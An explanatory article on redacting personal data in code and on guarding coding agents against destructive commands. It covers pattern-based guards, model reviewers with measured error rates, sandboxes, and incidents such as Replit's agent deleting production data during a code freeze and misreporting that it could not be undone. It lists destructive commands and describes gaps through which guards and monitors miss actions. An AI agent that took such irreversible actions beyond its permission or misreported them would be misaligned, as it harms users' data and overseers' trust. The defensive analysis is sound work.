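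*RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), an outside comparison that includes other personal data in code, tested 35 detectors on 200 documents, 16 of them code files. A detector's score is roughly the share of clearly sensitive items it masks, with a penalty for masking too much, and a perfect score is 1. On code, Privacy Filter scored 0.62, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.58 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.44. More than half of the detectors scored below 0.1, probably because they were designed for ordinary prose.

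With only 16 files, the difference between 0.62 and 0.58 means little. The files were also artificial, because the researchers found that public code rarely contains enough sensitive data for a test. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which may do better.

People disagree about what a detector should mask, so better models won't settle the question. Brynjólfsson and colleagues asked 85 people to redact some of the prose documents. The participants masked 89% of the items the researchers considered clearly sensitive, but only 48% of those whose sensitivity depended on context. Some people masked nearly all of the context-dependent items and others hardly any.

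OpenAI had the same problem with a collection of legal and medical questions in which only details about the person asking counted as personal. Privacy Filter also masked other people's details, and its precision was 41%. Training it on a tenth of the collection raised its precision to 96%. Much of the low initial precision therefore came from a different definition of personal data.

### Names and addresses that belong in code

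Much of the personal data in code is there on purpose. More than half of the names that BigCode's workers marked, and almost a third of the email addresses, were in licence headers, the notes at the top of a file that credit its authors. The widely used MIT License requires every copy to keep the copyright notice. BigCode had the workers label these cases separately because they may not need masking, but the detector could not learn to distinguish them, so BigCode trained it to treat all names alike.

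Masking can also break a program. This line tests a function that recognises valid email addresses:

`assert is_valid("ann.smith@mailbox.org")`

If a redaction program replaces the address with a marker that has no @, the test fails. Nobody runs the files in a training set, but a model that learns from many such lines may put markers in its suggestions. BigCode's first version handled this case better by replacing each email address with five random characters followed by `@example.com`. The result has the right format, and the domain is reserved for examples, so the address can't belong to anyone.

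Redaction for *CIDR* (2026), a collection of companies' code for research, works similarly. It replaces a company's internal server names with made-up ones that end in `example.invalid`. Each replacement is built from a hash, so the same name can get the same replacement everywhere. It finds client names with a plain word list, which should work better than Copilot's list of blocked words because a company knows who its clients are. But the search ignores case, so if a client is called Target, variables named `target` could be redacted too.

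An output filter has the same difficulty with a contact page, which needs the company's support address. The check that Salva describes for Copilot would cut the suggestion there. A filter could avoid many such cuts by allowing any address already in the prompt, because the programmer can usually see it in the open file. If an address is not in the prompt, the model has probably invented or memorised it, and the programmer loses little by typing the right one. Allowing addresses from the prompt would be risky for a coding agent that publishes its work, because an address from a private customer file could end up on a public page.

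## Blocking destructive commands: rule-based guards for coding agents

A coding agent that publishes a private address leaves the file it came from intact, but one wrong command can destroy the file. Command guards inspect each command before it runs, and most look for a fairly short list of well-known ones:

| Command | What it does |
|---|---|
| `rm -rf src` | Deletes the folder `src` and its contents without asking and without using the trash |
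| `git reset --hard` | Returns the project's files to the last commit and discards later changes |
| `git clean -f` | Deletes new files that git does not track yet |
| `git push --force` | Overwrites the history on the server with the local one |
| `DROP TABLE orders;` | Removes a database table and all its data |
| `TRUNCATE orders;` | Empties the table but keeps its structure |
| `DELETE FROM orders;` | Deletes every row, because no `WHERE` condition limits it |
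| `aws ec2 terminate-instances` | Permanently removes rented servers, usually with their main disk |

All of these commands have ordinary uses, and how much they destroy depends on whether the lost data can be recovered. Git can usually restore committed work for some weeks, even after a hard reset, but it generally has no copy of uncommitted changes. A database can undo a deletion while the transaction is open, but command-line clients normally commit each statement immediately.

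### One command through Destructive Command Guard

Destructive Command Guard, or dcg, is a free program that works with Claude Code, Codex and several other agents. Emanuel and Gordon's *destructive_command_guard 0.5.6* describes how it decides. Suppose that an agent wants to run `git reset --hard HEAD`:

1. The agent's software pauses and passes the command to a hook, a program that the user has registered to run at this point. Here the hook is dcg. It lets every tool other than the shell (the program that runs typed commands) through.
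2. It shortens full paths, so that `/usr/bin/git` becomes `git`.
3. It searches the command for keywords such as "git" and "rm". A command with none of them runs immediately.
4. It tries 34 safe patterns, including one for `git checkout -b`, which creates a branch. A match would end the check and let the command run, but none of them matches.
5. It tries 16 destructive patterns. One of them, `git\s+reset\s+--hard`, where `\s+` stands for one or more spaces, matches. Dcg refuses the command and suggests running `git stash` first, which sets the changes aside.

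In a sample trace, all this takes 13 millionths of a second. If no pattern of either kind had matched, the command would have run.

Dcg tries the safe patterns first because `git checkout` can create a branch or discard changes, depending on what follows it. Some distinctions fit into a single pattern:

`git\s+push\s+.*--force(?![-a-z])`

The last bracket means the next character must not be a hyphen or a lower-case letter. The pattern therefore matches `--force` but not `--force-with-lease`, a safer option that does not overwrite commits the user has not seen.

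Users can add more than 50 packs of rules for databases, cloud services and other systems. The documentation describes the pack for PostgreSQL, a popular database program, as on by default, but also uses it as an example of a pack to switch on. Users can check whether a command is blocked with `dcg test`, which evaluates the command without running it. A rule's advice can also be wrong. For `DROP TABLE`, dcg suggests `TRUNCATE` if the user only wants to remove the data, but `TRUNCATE` deletes the same rows and the PostgreSQL pack blocks it as well.

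Emanuel and Gordon say that lost work is worse than a few extra prompts, but also that blocking a legitimate command is more disruptive than missing a dangerous one. These principles conflict, and dcg follows the second when it encounters a problem. If it cannot finish analyzing a command within 200 milliseconds, it lets the command run.

### Codex's word check and CC Safety Net's parser

The command-line version of OpenAI's Codex has a simpler built-in check, which iceweasel-oai added in September 2025 in *core: add potentially dangerous command check*. According to the note on that change, Codex asks the user about any command the check flags, unless the user has already approved that command.

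The first version matched exact words. It flagged `git` followed by `reset` or `rm`, and `rm` followed by `-f` or `-rf`. So it missed `rm -r -f src`, which does the same as `rm -rf src`. It also flagged a plain `git reset`, which unstages files without changing their contents.

OpenAI later added more git rules in *fix: unsafe auto-approval of git commands*, including rules for `git clean --force` and for pushes that overwrite or delete a branch on the server. In February 2026 it removed all its git rules, so it also stopped flagging `git reset --hard`. McKinney explains in *Remove git commands from dangerous command checks* that the rules had blocked harmless work such as `git push --force-with-lease`. A narrower fix was available, since dcg's pattern distinguishes `--force-with-lease` from plain `--force` with a few characters.

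In July 2026 OpenAI extended the check to more ways of writing a forced `rm`, as Vaughan, in *Destructive Command Defence in Depth*, reports. (Vaughan still lists `git reset` among the flagged commands, although the February change had removed it.)

CC Safety Net identifies a command's program, options and targets before applying any rules, so extra spaces and reordered options make no difference (kenryu, 2026, *cc-safety-net*). If one command contains another, as in `bash -c 'git reset --hard'`, it also analyses the inner command, down to ten levels. The tool's page showed about 7,000 downloads a month in June 2026 and 148,000 in kenryu's November version.

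The three programs treat some common commands differently, going by dcg's documentation, CC Safety Net's from June and the first version of Codex's code:

| Command | dcg | CC Safety Net | Codex, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf ./build` | Blocks | Allows | Asks |
| `rm -rf ./src` | Blocks | Allows | Asks |
| `rm -r -f /` | Blocks | Blocks | Does not flag |
| `git reset --hard` | Blocks | Blocks | Asks |

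Parsing fixes the third row but doesn't help with the first two. The commands `rm -rf ./build` and `rm -rf ./src` have the same structure, but deleting `build` is usually harmless, while deleting `src` removes the program's source code. Dcg blocks both, which interrupts routine clean-up. CC Safety Net allows both because they stay inside the project folder, so it can let an agent delete a day's work. To distinguish them properly, a guard would have to check whether another copy of the files exists.

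### Commands that only mention a deletion

Neither of these commands deletes anything:

`grep "git reset --hard" documentation.md`

`git commit -m "Stop using rm -rf in the cleanup script"`

The first searches a file for some text, and the second saves a change with a description. A regular expression applied to the whole line would block both. To avoid this, dcg separates the parts of a command that will run from those that are only data. It ignores comments and much quoted text, but checks the quoted text after `bash -c` because Bash will run it.

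A rule-based guard can classify commands reliably only if it has correct information about how each program uses its arguments. `grep 'DROP TABLE users' notes.txt` searches for the quoted text, while `psql -c 'DROP TABLE users'` sends it to a database as an instruction. `ssh server 'rm -rf /srv/app'` runs the quoted command on another computer. No list of programs that execute their arguments can be complete, since anyone can write a new one.

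An agent can also write text as data and later run it as a program. If it writes a warning about `git reset --hard` into a manual, dcg correctly treats the warning as data. But if it writes the command into `cleanup.sh` and then runs that file, the command that runs the file contains only its name, and dcg does not look inside scripts run this way.

Some blocked commands discard work when that is the right thing to do. After a failed `git pull --rebase`, which tries to place local commits on top of new ones from the server, the usual recovery includes `git checkout -- .`, which discards uncommitted changes. Dcg used to block this command, and agents got stuck until a person stepped in. It now allows the command if it finds the folder that git creates while a rebase is in progress. This exception reduces false positives, but the discarded changes may still include something the user wanted.

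### Empty variables and conditions that match every row

This command is meant to empty a folder of temporary files:

`rm -rf $TMPDIR/*`

Before running `rm -rf $TMPDIR/*`, the shell replaces `$TMPDIR` with the temporary folder's name. If the name is `/tmp/agent7`, the command becomes `rm -rf /tmp/agent7/*` and deletes the contents of that folder, as intended. If the variable is unset or empty, the command becomes `rm -rf /*`, which deletes everything the user's account is allowed to delete. macOS normally sets this variable, but many Linux systems do not.

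Dcg's documentation lists this exact command among its safe patterns, and CC Safety Net's lists the same kind of target as allowed. Dcg stops checking once a command matches a safe pattern, so it never compares this one with its destructive patterns. A programmer can prevent the accident by writing `${TMPDIR:?}`, which makes the shell stop with an error if the variable is empty, but an agent won't necessarily do so.

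A variable can also point to the wrong folder. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted by Willison (2026), said that in most of a handful of deletions by GPT-5.6, the model tried to use `$HOME` for a temporary folder and then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

A guard could look up the variable's value before deciding. But a command can set the variable itself:

`TMPDIR=$(./pick-folder); rm -rf $TMPDIR/*`

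To find out which folder this deletes, the guard would have to run `pick-folder`, which may have effects of its own. Codex applies its rules for approved commands cautiously. According to OpenAI, it splits a script such as `git add . && rm -rf /` into two commands and applies the strictest rule that matches either, so permission for `git add` does not cover the deletion. Codex splits a script to check each part only if the script is made of plain words, with no variables or wildcards such as `*`.

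Databases have the same problem. A rule against `DELETE` without a condition would let this statement through:

`DELETE FROM orders WHERE created_at < '2027-01-01';`

In December 2026 the condition matches every order in the table. Perhaps the year should have been 2017. The same rule would block `DELETE FROM import_test;`, which is harmless if the table contains only test data. A better check would count the rows the condition matches and compare that number with the size of the table.

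*oops-guard* (2026) describes a similar guard for people who type commands themselves. Before a destructive command runs, the guard shows how many files it would delete, which database it targets or whether there is uncommitted work. This gives the person a better reason to stop than a warning that `rm -rf` is dangerous, which they have probably seen many times.

### Why no guard can be right about every program

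More information reduces the errors but cannot remove all of them. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually finish. It follows that no guard can determine, for every possible program, whether running it will delete data.

Suppose that someone has built a perfect guard, which can always determine whether a script would delete the user's home folder. Take any program `p` that deletes nothing itself, and give the guard this script:

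`./p; rm -rf ~`

The shell starts the second command only after `p` finishes, so the script deletes the home folder if `p` finishes and leaves it alone if `p` runs forever. By judging the script correctly, the guard would also determine whether `p` finishes. Turing proved that no program can do this for every `p`, so no such guard can exist.

(Strictly, the proof is about computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, but far too many to check.)

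Despite the proof, a guard can catch every deletion if it refuses every script that it cannot prove harmless, though it will also refuse some harmless ones. The proof also does not explain most of the mistakes above, which are much simpler. For example, a guard that checks only the text `./deploy.sh` cannot tell what is in the file.

### Allowlists, and what people put in them

Dcg is mainly a denylist, which blocks known dangers and allows everything else. *safe-chains 0.179.0* describes an allowlist, a checker that approves only the commands it recognises as safe and leaves all others to the user. If several commands are joined together, each has to pass. An allowlist stops a new deletion tool from the start, while a denylist lets it through until someone writes a rule for it.

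The drawback is that users get more permission requests. *runok 0.2.0* gives an example from Claude Code, where the user had already allowed the agent to read the project's history with `git log`. When the agent put the comment `# check logs` on the line above the command, the text no longer matched the rule, so Claude Code asked for permission anyway. Runok parses the command to avoid this.

People who are tired of permission prompts add broad allow rules. By June 2026, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had allowed an interpreter such as Python, according to Anthropic. An interpreter can run any program, including one that deletes files, so allowing one is nearly as permissive as allowing any shell command. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a model reviews commands, ignores both kinds of rule.

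OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority had allowed all commands that begin with "python". One settings file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another agent without the usual restrictions.

An allowlist can also depend on location. In one of its modes, Claude Code automatically approves a fixed set of file commands, including `rm`, within the working folder (Anthropic). This is convenient, but it lets the agent delete source code in `src` without approval, just as it can delete generated files in `build`.

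For tools other than the shell, Codex can use a label supplied by the tool's maker. It always prompts for approval before a call labelled as destructive (OpenAI). This avoids guessing from the text, but the maker must add the label and have the same idea of what counts as destructive.

### Instructions compared with enforcement

The easiest protection to add is an instruction to the agent, such as "never discard uncommitted work". It covers cases that no pattern describes, and models usually follow it. But the instruction works only if the model applies it, and the model may treat the uncommitted files as disposable. Kenryu built CC Safety Net after Claude Code wiped out hours of work, and concluded that such instructions cannot replace a technical limit.

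A hook runs before every shell command, regardless of what the model decides, as long as it is still installed. Emanuel and Gordon warn that Claude Code can silently remove dcg's entry when it rewrites its own settings file. They recommend a small script that checks for the entry each time the user opens a terminal.

A guard can also fail while it is running. Dcg lets through commands it cannot analyse, while CC Safety Net has a strict mode that blocks them. Vaughan recommends blocking when an agent works unattended, because nobody is there to notice a mistake. This seems right for deletions, since a stopped agent can be restarted in the morning. Strictness can make everyday use harder, though, and kenryu has relaxed CC Safety Net in one respect. In June, invalid settings files from an older version could make it block commands until the user repaired the files. By November, it fell back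 to safe defaults when a settings file was broken.

None of these guards can reliably stop an agent that is trying to get past it. Emanuel and Gordon designed dcg for agents that run destructive commands by mistake.

### Checking code before it runs

A destructive command inside a script is easier to catch when the agent writes the script than when it runs it. Dcg has a scanning mode for static analysis, which means examining a program without running it. This mode extracts the lines of a file that a computer would execute and applies the usual rules to them. In a Dockerfile, which contains instructions for building a software environment, it checks the lines that begin with `RUN` and skips those that only copy files or set values.

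To check short programs inside a command, such as `python -c "..."`, dcg first searches quickly for signs of an embedded program, then extracts the program and turns it into a syntax tree, which represents its structure. The tree lets dcg distinguish a call to `shutil.rmtree`, Python's folder-deleting function, from a comment that mentions it. But the tree does not show what value `path` will have in `shutil.rmtree(path)`.

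Meta's CodeShield applies static analysis to all kinds of model-written code. Its first layer is fast pattern matching. If that finds something suspicious, a second layer runs a slower analysis that takes the code's structure into account. Like dcg's keyword test, this saves time because most code needs only the fast step. On hand-labelled samples, Meta measured 96% precision and 79% recall for the detector on which CodeShield is based.

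Those figures are for insecure code, such as outdated hash functions or database queries that a stranger could manipulate. They don't show how well CodeShield would prevent deletions, because a script can delete the wrong folder without containing a security hole. Whether code is insecure also depends on how it is used. An outdated hash function is dangerous for storing passwords but usually fine for spotting duplicate photos.

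### Models that review commands

Neither dcg's nor CC Safety Net's documentation gives measured error rates. Anthropic and OpenAI have published some for models that review an agent's actions.

Anthropic's auto mode gives the reviewing model the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into approving something. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no review. For the rest, a fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to a second stage, which reasons about them before deciding. Anthropic measured both stages on its employees' use of Claude Code:

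| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Dangerous actions missed (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first has flagged. It therefore removes most false alarms, but it cannot catch dangerous actions that the first stage missed and may release some that it flagged. If 10,000 harmless actions and ten dangerous ones reached the system, it would block about 40 of the harmless ones and eight of the dangerous ones. Most alarms would still be false, but they cause little disruption because the agent usually finds another way to do the job.

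The 17% is less certain because it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases, so Anthropic probably averaged several runs. All 52 cases were real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, which makes them better evidence than invented attacks.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the command as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, it treated a user's request to clean up a pull request as permission for the agent to force-push. No pattern could have determined whether to block the push, because the same command would have been fine if the user had asked for it.

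Auto mode did somewhat better on the planted commands, blocking 89% of them, while only 13.6% of Anthropic's paid testers refused them. In 800 of the 1,053 cases, it blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in six it would have allowed one that the tester refused. These commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous, so they were presumably easier to catch than the 52 real cases.

OpenAI's reviewer for Codex examines only actions that would cross the boundary of a sandbox, a restricted environment enforced by the operating system. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions:

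- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review.
- 713 crossed the boundary with the reviewer's approval.
- Seven did not get approval. In four of these cases Codex found a safer way, and in three it stopped to ask the user.

The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far. As a test of usability, it was also given requests from real use that people had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. It may have been correct to refuse some of the other 0.9%, since people often approve things without reading them.

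Auto mode did much worse in a harder test described in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, missing 81% of the actions it should have stopped. The test used 128 deliberately ambiguous server administration scenarios. One reason for the misses was that the reviewing model isn't shown edits to files inside the project. Agents could make risky changes through these edits, because a project's settings file can control a live server. The 81% is consistent with Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used different actions and this one was designed to be difficult.

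A reviewing model can also become too strict after a small change. According to Vaughan (2026), OpenAI released new instructions for its reviewer on 9 July 2026, and it then treated ordinary uploads to private repositories as data theft and flagged routine package releases and scripts that replace old credentials. OpenAI restored the previous instructions four days later. A faulty pattern can cause similar trouble, but it is easier to find and correct.

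### Sandboxes, copies and narrow permissions

A sandbox limits what a command can do without having to recognise the command. In Codex's usual sandbox, an agent can change files in the project folder but needs approval to change others or to use the network. Claude Code offers a similar sandbox (Anthropic). If an empty `$TMPDIR` turns an agent's command into `rm -rf /*` there, the operating system refuses to delete files outside the permitted folders, however the agent wrote the command and even if it was inside a script.

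jai's *Security Model* describes a sandbox from Stanford whose casual mode mainly protects files outside the agent's folder from being changed. It offers less protection against the agent reading them, for which jai has a strict mode.

A sandbox does not protect the files that the agent is allowed to change. Kenryu points out that `git reset --hard`, `git stash clear` and `rm -rf .` can all run inside one, and together they could destroy everything in the project that exists nowhere else. OpenAI's reviewer would not help, because it does not check actions inside the sandbox. This is the strongest reason to also run a guard such as dcg or CC Safety Net.

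Another approach is to make destructive commands reversible. *omamori 0.9.6* describes a macOS tool that moves files to the Trash when an agent runs `rm -r`, and saves uncommitted changes with `git stash` before a hard reset. The tool still has to recognise the command, but a false positive only uses some disk space. It blocks forced pushes outright, which change a server it does not control.

Backups protect against destructive commands that nobody thought to block. Committing code often and pushing it to a server is an easy way to back it up, but this doesn't cover databases or files that git ignores. A backup is also of little use if the agent's account can delete it.

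Permissions can rule out whole kinds of damage in advance. In PostgreSQL, an administrator can let an account called `agent` read every table in the usual part of a database:

`GRANT SELECT ON ALL TABLES IN SCHEMA public TO agent;`

If the agent's database account has only read access, the database rejects its `DROP`, `TRUNCATE` and `DELETE` statements, including a `DELETE` with the wrong date. Read access is enough for an agent that writes reports. An agent that changes table structure needs more rights, which it can have on a copy of the database. A person then runs the finished change on the original.

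## When coding agents deleted production data

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit, an online service whose agent builds apps from plain-language requests. He had no separate copy of the database for the agent to work on. The agent worked directly on production data, the live data an app depends on, and deleted it.

### Replit's agent and the code freeze

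According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Lemkin and the agent had built a front end, the part of an app that users see, for a database of business contacts over nine days. Replit hosted both the app and the database. Lemkin then declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the code. The agent had also been told to show all proposed changes before making them, according to SFist (2025). Neither rule seems to have been technically enforced.

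The database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent "in development" had deleted production data and said this should never be possible, according to Dhaka Stream. Lemkin's claim that the agent also made up reports and user data rests on his own posts and screenshots.

Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the agent, when asked what had happened, replied that it had panicked. That reply is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model asked to account for a disaster will write something that sounds like an explanation, and panic is one a person might give. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that the deletion could not be undone. The Stack found that Replit's documentation described a rollback that also reverses database changes, and Replit recovered the data. An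 owner who believes such a claim and keeps working could lose more, because a later rollback discards everything done after the checkpoint.

Replit does not seem to have published the exact command. Apps of this kind often change their databases through a shortcut such as `npm run db:push`, which compares the tables described in the code with those in the database and alters the database to match. The tool generates the SQL itself, so a filter that searches the agent's command for `DROP TABLE` would not catch a dropped table. Blocking the shortcut at all times would have delayed ordinary work, since new features often need new columns. But no ordinary changes were due during the freeze, so blocking all database changes then would not have delayed any work.

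Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, lists Replit's changes: automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss the code without changing it. Users can then enforce a freeze without relying on the agent to follow instructions.

### PocketOS and a request to its hosting provider

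PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that an agent had deleted the company's production database and the backups of its storage volume (a virtual disk) with one request to Railway, the company's hosting provider. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. The deletion happened on a Friday afternoon in late April 2026 and took nine seconds.

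The agent had been doing a routine job in the staging environment, where developers test changes, when it found mismatched credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, which contained the live database, according to Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026). By Crane's account, the access token was created for managing web domains, but Railway accepted it for any operation, including deletions. He also says Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so the deletion erased three months of backups too.

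Railway's interface takes requests in a format called GraphQL. Without the token, a request to delete a volume looks roughly like this:

`curl "$RAILWAY_API" -d '{"query": "mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: \"8f2c\") }"}'`

The request contains neither `rm` nor `DROP TABLE`. A guard could block `curl`, but agents use it all the time to download files and test whether a page loads. Blocking `curl` only when it appears with the word "delete" would catch this request, but also a test of PocketOS's own button for deleting a reservation. A rule for `volumeDelete` would be precise, but somebody has to write such a rule for every provider before the accident, and an agent that sends the request from a short Python script may still get past it. The identifier `8f2c` also doesn't show whether the volume belongs to staging, where deleting it might be fine, or to production.

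Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. If those rules were in its instructions, they did not stop it, but the list doesn't explain why. The Replit agent's claim that it had panicked has the same weakness.

Railway's response supports the claim that the deletion happened, but Crane is still the main source for the details about the token and the rules. Railway at first indicated that it could not recover the database. It later restored the data and extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back*. Tom's Hardware had found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Because the delay policy already existed, the deletion request presumably came through a route that the policy did not cover.

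### GPT-5.6 and the home folder

The July 2026 deletions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly of personal files, are better documented in that one victim reported the exact command and OpenAI investigated. Matt Shumer, an AI investor, was running Codex on a clean-up task in its high-autonomy Ultra mode. A second agent reviewing the work got the value of `$HOME` wrong and ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`, deleting most of the files in his home folder (AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*).

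A command guard can easily catch this command. Any rule for recursive deletion matches it, and so would a narrower rule that protects only home folders and doesn't interrupt the removal of build files. Codex had been able to flag `rm -rf` since 2025, but Shumer still lost his files, perhaps because the mode he used did not require approval.

The narrower rule works only when the folder's name is written out. The `$HOME` mistake that OpenAI's Sottiaux described could happen in two steps:

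`export HOME=$(mktemp -d)`

`rm -rf "$HOME"`

If both lines run in the same shell, the second deletes an empty temporary folder. But agents often start a new shell for each command, and in a new shell `$HOME` is the real home folder again, so the same line would delete that instead.

In the statement Willison quotes, Sottiaux added that the deletions mostly happened with full access on and both the sandbox and the automatic reviewer off. The sandbox would have been enough here, since a home folder lies outside the project. Days after Shumer's loss, the engineer Bruno Lemos wrote that the same model had deleted his entire production database (Slashdot), which a mix-up over `$HOME` can hardly explain. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes three developers' reports. In one, the damage began after the requested task was finished. When Ticong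 wrote in mid-July, nobody had confirmed a common flaw behind the reports.

By August, OpenAI had instructed Codex not to reuse system variables such as `$HOME`, tightened the automated checks on risky deletions and trained the models against destructive behaviour, according to Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) adds that deletion commands now verify their target first and that users can no longer switch on full access by accident. Verifying the target is the most promising of these changes for the two-line example, provided Codex does it in the shell where the deletion will run.

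### Test databases and clean-up scripts

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes another case from July 2026, in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's production database for the test database. The project used Prisma, a tool for managing a database's structure. Its command `prisma migrate reset` deletes all the data and rebuilds the tables, and developers routinely run it on test databases. The command does not name a database. Prisma usually reads the address from a settings file, so the same command can erase test data or live data depending on the folder it is run in. Whether or not the agent used this command, a rule strict enough to protect the live database would also have blocked resets of the test one, unless the guard looked up the address.

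Other deletions happened inside scripts. In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a Windows project in 103 seconds and damaged the project's Git data. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* attributes this to a clean-up script, written by the agent, that failed to recognise certain links. These links look like folders but point to other folders, so a script that mistakes one for an ordinary folder can delete the files in the folder it points to. Someone reading the script beforehand could easily have missed the mistake, because it depends on what is on the disk. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the story rests on a Reddit post that has since been deleted.

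In early 2026 a clean-up script written by Codex deleted all but 34 kilobytes of the 3 terabytes a company kept on S3, Amazon's file storage service, though the company got its data back (dev.ua's *Now I have no idea how to explain this to my boss*). The script was meant to remove only the files that nothing in a database referred to. The developer wanted a large deletion, so a rule against deleting would have blocked the task itself. A limit on the amount would have been more useful. The developer expected to remove hundreds of gigabytes, and a script that stopped before deleting more than half of the storage could have done that and still prevented the accident.

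### Credentials, delays and backups

The table gives a judgement on whether three other protections would have helped. "Separate credentials" means the agent has an account or token limited to what its task needs.

| Case | Separate credentials | Delayed deletion | Independent backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Would have prevented it | Would have made it reversible | Replit had one and used it |
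| PocketOS | Would have prevented it | Would have made it reversible | Would have shortened the crisis |
| Shumer's home folder | Would have prevented it, with a separate user account | Would have made it reversible | Would have saved most files |
| Opus 5 | Would have prevented it | Would have made it reversible | Saved only part of the data |
| Windows project | Little help | Would have made it reversible | Would have saved work already copied elsewhere |
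| S3 storage | Little help | Would have made it reversible | Would have saved most files |

Separate credentials help little in the last two rows because the agent needed permission to delete things in the same place where it deleted too much. They help most when the deletion is unrelated to the task, as when the agent used a token meant for web domains.

A delay helps in every row, but only if it applies to every way of deleting, the agent cannot shorten it, and it lasts long enough for someone to notice the deletion. PocketOS found out quickly because its customers could not work. If an agent deletes an old archive on a Friday afternoon, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday afternoon, possibly before anyone has looked.

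*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) applies the idea to ordinary files. Its file system, YoloFS, holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them and keeps snapshots that the agent can return to. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents corrected their own mistakes in eight, and the user could review the changes in all 11 before they became final. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed less user input than the usual setup, with the same success rate. YoloFS could have saved Shumer's files and the Windows project, but not the PocketOS volume, because the agent's request went to another company's computers.

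Backups fail more often than their owners expect. PocketOS lost its volume backups along with the original volume, and the Windows developer's local Git history, which can serve as a backup, was in the same folder as the project. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an October 2026 case in which an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season and the backup also failed. A company can test its backup by restoring from it before giving an agent access. Even a good backup misses changes made after it, which for a rental firm could be a morning's bookings.

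### How often this happens

We can't answer this from the publicised cases. People are more likely to post about a spectacular loss than a small one, companies have reasons to keep quiet, and an agent's written apology makes a better story. People can also blame the wrong program. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one user says that Codex was supposed to delete unnecessary files in a project but instead deleted 700 GB from the computer's main drive. In a later report in the same thread, the log contains no deletion command for the folder that disappeared.

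The largest count comes from *Agent-Inflicted Damage* by Cyera, a data security company that sells protection against this kind of damage. Cyera started with more than 7,200 public reports and verified 344 cases of damage to organisations between September 2023 and May 2026, including 188 with no outside attacker. Its researchers have elsewhere described the 188 as the cases that reached production systems, which is a different measure. A breakdown by NHI Mgmt Group lists 137 cases, about four a month, as real-world damage, a category that combines deletions with destroyed code and financial harm. It lists another 59 under weak access control and bypassed safeguards. The two categories total 196, more than 188, so either some cases are counted twice or the categories include attacks. The number of accidental deletions in the collection is therefore unclear.

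A count of incidents also doesn't give a rate unless we know how many sessions people ran. Sottiaux spoke of "a handful of reports" and called such deletions extremely rare. He may well be right, but users may still keep losing data. If one agent session in a million ended in a serious deletion and people ran ten million sessions a day, there would be ten such deletions daily.

A poll would not reliably measure how often agents cause such harm either. Sutter's *Poll* asked readers whether they had seen an agent delete production data or cause other harm, and let them include incidents they had heard about from a witness. One accident in a large office could therefore produce dozens of "yes" answers. People who have had an accident are also more likely to respond.

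Tests by the developers at least have a known number of trials. OpenAI measures how well its models preserve a user's changes and avoid accidental destruction, as it explained for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 seems to have done worse on that measure than its predecessor, according to thezvi in *GPT-5.6*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also reports that, in simulations of real use, Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI published the card on July 9, about when users began to report deletions. The simulations support the view that the model was somewhat more prone to such mistakes, but they don't measure the risk for someone using it with a sandbox and a reviewer.

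Reports of this kind have continued with newer models. In November 2026 a user of GPT-6 Sol complained that Codex, told to reboot a server, had destroyed the containers (isolated packages of software) running on it, at a cost of more than $10,000 (lasertiger, in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*). This is one person's account. Hosting companies could supply better evidence, because they know how many deletions made with an agent's token their customers later ask them to reverse.
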